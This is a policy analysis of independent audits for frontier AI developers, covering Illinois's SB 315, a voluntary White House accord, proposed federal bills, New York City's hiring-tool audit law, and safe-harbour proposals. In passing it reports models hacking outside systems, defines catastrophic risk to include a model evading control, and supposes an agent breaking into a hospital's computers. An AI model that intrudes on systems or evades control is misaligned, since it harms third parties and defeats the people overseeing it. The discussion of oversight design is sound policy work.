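For two decades, accounting has combined re-checks with a system in which clients choose their auditors. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects a selection of audits every year. In its 2023 inspections, about 46% of the audits it examined had at least one serious deficiency, usually because the auditor had gathered too little evidence for its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately look at riskier ones. Still, auditors made serious mistakes even though they knew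 their work might be inspected, which suggests that licensing and re-checks reduce the problem without preventing it.

Even a strict verifier can do little if the law requires it to examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology points to New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An employer does not need a lenient auditor if the required audit covers only what the employer is willing to show.

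Accreditors in other fields check testing laboratories by sending several of them the same sample, whose value the accreditor already knows, and comparing the results. An AI regulator could do the same with a model in which it had planted a fault. This would expose verifiers that lack skill, but it might miss those that favour paying clients, because a verifier that recognised the test would have no client to please and good reason to be thorough. The regulator would therefore also have to repeat some of the audits that developers had paid for.

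## The case for and against a standardised verification regime

A regulator can repeat an audit only if the developer has already had one. Illinois is the only American state that will require frontier developers to have audits, starting in 2028. People who want wider rules disagree about who should check AI systems, what criteria to use, and what should happen after a bad result. Opponents doubt that compulsory checks would improve safety, or think that companies can police themselves.

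### The designs on offer

#### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and the governor signed the bill in July. The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

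From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, a crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. The company itself decides at what point a model's abilities become dangerous and which safeguards to apply then.

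From the same date, each company must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to one section, which covers the framework, the company's reports on new models and the truthfulness of its statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor need not check it. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to test a model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations in general.

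The auditor must have employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must show the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on the company's premises without taking notes.

The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, provided it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The state agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted version, so officials may know little more than the public. The Act specifies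 when a company must hire its auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

#### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
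2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord does mention that the government might later turn the measures into law.

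In early December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the January date. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have set no date for the auditors to finish.

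The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards that the controls must meet. An auditor could use that month to point out gaps in a draft, but would then judge controls it had helped to design.

#### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government set the goals and require companies to buy regulatory services from private firms that it licensed. These firms would compete to find the best ways of meeting the goals. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. California's SB 813 is a looser, voluntary version of the idea.

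Suppose the government decides that agents used by banks may leak account details at most once in ten million calls. One licensed firm might audit the vendors' code, while another might monitor live calls. If the government can count the leaks, it can withdraw the licence of a firm whose clients exceed the limit, without knowing which method is better.

If catastrophes are rare, the government would have almost none to count. Suppose the developers supervised by a strict firm together have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those supervised by a lenient firm have a 1% chance. After five years, the strict firm has a 99.5% chance of a clean record (0.999⁵), and the lenient one has a 95% chance (0.99⁵). The government would probably see two identical records, and developers would have good reason to choose the cheaper or more lenient firm. To tell the two apart, officials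 would have to judge the firms' methods, which requires the expertise that the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

#### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

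| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Rule for release | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval first | No binding federal safety standards |

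The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, models in 2026 took only about seven months to progress from AISI's small, weakly defended practice network to its hardest one.

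SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills.

### The argument for a common regime

Supporters rarely set out their whole argument, but it rests on four premises:

- Outsiders cannot check developers' claims for themselves.
- Common criteria would make results comparable.
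- One accepted result could replace many separate checks.
- Findings would change what developers and governments do.

#### Outsiders cannot check for themselves

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, an audit might add little once companies have to publish their claims, because researchers can test the public models, employees can report wrongdoing, and the state can punish false statements.

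This works better for released models than for those a company uses only internally, which outsiders cannot test. It also depends on the company publishing what its staff know. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside the company had information that outsiders could not have got from its published documents, but that an auditor who could interview staff and read internal messages might have found.

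*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes Illinois's audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff goes further and supports legally requiring "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. His reasoning is sound for unreleased models and internal decisions, and it supports checks by people with access to both.

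#### Common criteria make results comparable

Comparable results would let a buyer or regulator tell which developer is more careful, but an audit requirement produces them only if the auditors apply the same criteria. In Illinois, each company writes its own framework, so companies with different levels of caution could all be found in substantial compliance. The accord has the same weakness, because each company sets its own internal standards.

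The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains why a common list of criteria is hard to write. The group, which campaigns for civil liberties, thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

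Comparability is a reason for common rules only where people have agreed on what to measure. Regulators could begin with shared definitions and a common report format that includes how much access the auditor had, before setting any pass marks.

Criteria must also be public for outsiders to judge them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework the federal government uses to review frontier models before release.

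#### One accepted result replaces many

If three governments each require a separate $1 million audit of the same five developers, the audits cost $15 million. Sharing one audit of each developer would cut that to $5 million, though the larger saving may be in auditors' time. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors in Illinois at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

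Illinois already lets a developer comply with the Act by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state decides that the standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reporting, whereas Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. The White House accord would almost certainly not qualify because it is voluntary, but a federal law that made audits compulsory might.

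Relying on one result also removes a safeguard. Suppose an audit has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault. If three governments each commissioned an independent audit, all three audits would miss the fault only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If the governments shared one audit, they would all be unaware of the fault 30% of the time. In practice, the same small firm might do all three audits and repeat its mistake, so sharing one audit would lose less protection than in this example. Governments could share routine checks of documents and controls and still pay for a second opinion on the most serious dangers.

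#### Findings change decisions

An accurate report achieves little if nobody acts on it. Under the Illinois law, an auditor can recommend improvements and the public can read the redacted report, but the state cannot block a model on the basis of the auditor's findings. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a company's first violation of the law and up to $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the audit rule covers, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. Bad publicity or a nervous board may well influence such a company more than the fine.

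The accord relies on the board, and the accounts of OpenAI's ignored warnings suggest that senior people can receive information without changing what they do. An independent committee would make it harder for executives to keep a warning to themselves. But its members would still have a duty to a company that loses money when it delays a release.

All three federal bills would let the government act on a bad result. This makes the findings more useful, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. A false alarm in an Illinois audit leads to an awkward report and perhaps a legal dispute, while under a licensing law it could keep a useful model off the market for months. An administration could also use a vague power to punish a company it disliked. A power to block models therefore needs published criteria and a quick appeal, which an advisory audit can do without.

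The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that more accurate findings can change behaviour. Pollution fell mainly among the factories that had most to fear from the regulator, so the trial supports an audit law backed by a regulator that can act, but gives much less support to voluntary audits.

### New York's experiment with compulsory audits

New York City has already tried to get information about AI systems by requiring companies to publish audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

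The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 30% of women and 40% of men for interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Everyone uses the same formula, so the results should be comparable. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. In some circumstances, an employer may also rely on an audit that uses other employers' data, which may be a poor guide to how the tool treats its own applicants.

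In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. Although the 18 reports amount to only 4.6% of the employers, the compliance rate could be much higher, because the law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. About 92% of covered employers complied if the law covered 5% of the 391, but only about 23% did if it covered 20%. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer, because employers publish nothing whether they have no covered tool or are breaking the law.

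New York City did little to check whether employers were complying with its law on automated hiring tools. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Applicants were unlikely to complain because most would not know how an employer had screened them. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the department.

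Local Law 144 therefore shows that a legal duty to publish audits can yield very little information, though not that every such duty will. Illinois has avoided the worst problem by using revenue and computing power to decide which companies must have an audit. These companies must also file disclosure statements with the state from January 2027, so officials can compare the list of filers with the published reports and see which companies haven't published one. This is much easier with a handful of famous companies than with thousands of employers.

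Illinois has not solved the separate problem that audits have no pass mark. Its residents will probably be able to find every audit report, but the reports may show only that each company did roughly what it had promised.

### The argument against a common regime

Opponents also rely on several claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others:

- A pass gives people false reassurance.
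- Compliance takes time and money away from safety work.
- The fixed costs favour large companies.
- Checking a company against its own framework proves little.
- Different jurisdictions will impose conflicting rules.

#### A pass gives false reassurance

Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, warns that when an audit leaves out major risks, customers may mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement. A newspaper could headline its report on an Illinois audit "AI company passes safety audit", although the auditor had tested no models.

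Whether this does net harm depends on how people respond. Suppose an audit leads a developer to make fixes that cut the rate of harmful failures by a share e, but reassured customers use the system k times as much. Total harm rises if

k × (1 − e) > 1

If the fixes prevent 20% of failures, harm rises once use grows by more than 25%. This calculation leaves out any benefits the extra use may bring. But an audit that achieves little can do harm if people trust it too much, especially when they start using a system for riskier tasks.

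Regulators can reduce this danger by requiring reports to list what the auditor did not examine and by banning badges that suggest more than the auditor concluded. They cannot make a certificate that declares a frontier model safe in general reliable, because no tester can yet rule out every dangerous ability or hidden objective. The objection therefore rules out any regime built around such a certificate, but does not necessarily rule out one whose auditors report narrower conclusions.

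#### Compliance displaces safety work

The people who can answer an auditor's questions about dangerous capabilities are often the ones who study them. If a developer has 50 safety researchers and five of them spend three months of the year on an audit, it loses 2.5% of its safety researchers' time. That seems a small loss if the audit finds something. But audit firms also need to hire such researchers, and each one they hire leaves a developer, university or institute with one fewer.

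Latham & Watkins think developers that already comply with the California and New York laws will need only modest adjustments to comply with most of the Illinois Act, apart from the audit. The extra burden should therefore be small, at least for companies that already keep good records.

The law firm Cooley warns developers that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and that its findings could be used as evidence in court. It advises companies to consider how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to audits. A company that took this warning too far might discourage engineers from writing down their doubts, although those notes would help the auditor and the engineers' colleagues.

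The objection that verification takes up experts' time applies to some degree to any regime that examines companies closely. It would be decisive only if the checks found little. A legislature can reduce the time needed by accepting documents that developers already produce, as Illinois does for reports on new models.

#### Fixed costs favour incumbents

A $1 million audit costs 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, 0.2% for one that takes in $500 million, and 5% for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Large companies might therefore welcome a rule that they can easily afford and their future rivals cannot. In October 2025, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Schiff, however, is glad that the biggest AI companies are asking for regulation.

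A company can benefit from a rule and still be right about the danger, so its motive doesn't settle whether the rule is good. The cost to start-ups is a better test. Illinois exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the audit, which largely answers Sacks's complaint about the direct cost. The original version of the FRONTIER Act also varied its requirements with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

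Exempting small companies is risky because they can also release dangerous models. If a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may use the model before the company's revenue approaches the threshold. A regulator could instead base the duty on a model's capabilities and pay for small developers' audits from a fund financed by large ones. Small companies may also need an audit to win customers even if the law exempts them. Desai argues that assurance should be practical for smaller developers and match the risks. The objection applies to a uniform rule, but not to one with sensible tiers or subsidies.

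#### Checking a company against its own framework proves little

The most serious objection to the Illinois law is that a more cautious company can get a worse audit report than a less cautious one whose model is equally dangerous. Suppose company A promises not to release a model that raises novices' success rate on a weapons-related task by more than five percentage points, while company B sets its limit at 50 points. Both then release models that raise the rate by ten points. The auditor has to report a material deviation at A but can find that B substantially complied.

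A company that understands this has a reason to make weaker or vaguer promises. If it sees it is about to break its framework, it can loosen the limit and publish a justification within 30 days. An honest auditor would then judge it against the looser limit.

Supporters can reply that a company that breaks its own safety rules under commercial pressure is probably not managing risk well, and that an outside auditor can reveal this. Because the frameworks are public, critics can also see that B's limit is ten times as high as A's and ask why. Mary Edly-Allen, the state senator who sponsored the law, says it aims to set "clear expectations for transparency, accountability and public safety" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The audit can contribute to transparency and accountability even if it cannot show that a model is safe.

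The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring models to meet standards set by the government, so A and B would face the same limit. The government would have to choose that limit, however, and revise it as testing methods improved. Until it can do so for a particular danger, legislators could set a minimum that every framework must meet and make auditors report each company's limits side by side. The objection is a good reason not to treat an audit against a company's own rules as proof of safety, but it doesn't rule out a regime with outside criteria.

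#### Different jurisdictions impose conflicting rules

Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an "emerging patchwork". Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a de facto national standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The second description fits the frontier-model rules better. For example, California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A developer that reports to all three states within 72 hours meets all three deadlines.

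Rules strictly conflict only if obeying one means breaking another. A state might require a company to publish something that the federal government had classified, but the Illinois law lets companies redact material to comply with federal law. Companies are more likely to face duplicate audits than contradictory rules, and jurisdictions could reduce the duplication by recognising each other's audits.

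The dispute is also about who should make the rules. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a House draft released in June offered twice-yearly audits of the leading developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws.

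The Trump administration has strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks Illinois's audit requirement may make its law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the laws in California and New York, though it considers it far from clear that a challenge will come. A single federal regime would be simpler for developers. But if Congress overrode the states before a federal regulator had begun work, developers might face no compulsory audits in the meantime. Conflicting rules are a reason to coordinate regimes rather than to have none.

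### Self-policing or legislation

The accord's supporters want quite different things to follow it. Basu reports that Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed it but called it only "a start". Schiff thinks legislation is necessary and cites social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves companies to regulate themselves.

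Self-policing is faster than legislation. The signatories are due to have auditors a year before Illinois requires any, and they can change their methods without waiting for a legislature. Their auditors could also discover which checks are worth making compulsory. But nothing obliges a company to publish its auditor's findings or to keep an auditor whose findings it dislikes, and the companies that most need checking can decline to sign.

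A reasonable test of the accord is whether the six companies publish their auditors' names, terms and main findings during 2027. Those details would give legislators useful evidence for writing a law, and without them the public will know only that the companies hired auditors.

### Legal protection for verified developers

Some proposals offer developers a safe harbour, meaning legal protection in return for accepting outside checks. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could choose to seek certification from private bodies that the government authorised and oversaw. In exchange, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. California's legislators considered a similar defence for SB 813 but dropped it.

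Supporters argue that protection from lawsuits would encourage developers to take part voluntarily. It could also make developers more candid, because they would have less reason to hide problems from their auditors. Opponents reply that it would leave injured people without compensation when an auditor had made a mistake, and would reward developers for choosing auditors who overlook problems.

Simple arithmetic shows that the amount of protection matters. Suppose a developer expects to pay $5 million a year in damages. A careful audit costs $1 million and would lead to repairs that halve the damages. A superficial audit costs $300,000 and changes nothing. The developer's total yearly cost is:

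| Protection for an audited developer | With a careful audit | With a superficial audit | With no audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.5 million | $5.3 million | $5 million |
| Half of damages | $2.25 million | $2.8 million | $5 million |
| All damages | $1 million | $0.3 million | $5 million |

A careful audit is cheaper for the developer overall when protection covers none or half of the damages, but a superficial one is cheaper once protection covers more than 72%. Full protection therefore removes the developer's financial reason to want its faults found.

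Even partial protection can lead developers to buy the wrong audits. A developer that expects only $1 million in damages would buy no audit without protection. With half its damages covered, it would buy the superficial audit, because its total cost would be $800,000, compared with $1.25 million for the careful one. More developers would then hold a certificate without being any safer. A safe harbour can work only if the regulator can tell careful audits from superficial ones and withdraws protection from developers that misled their auditors.

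A legislature can protect candid disclosure without shielding developers from injury claims. Illinois exempts the unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers it holds from freedom-of-information requests. It also excuses statements about risk that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Neither rule gives a developer a defence if its model injures somebody, although the Act gives injured people no new right to sue.

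The SAFE AI Act would instead increase developers' liability by making them responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital's computers, a clean audit report would not by itself excuse the developer from paying. Developers would therefore have a reason to hire auditors who are likely to find such faults before they cause harm.
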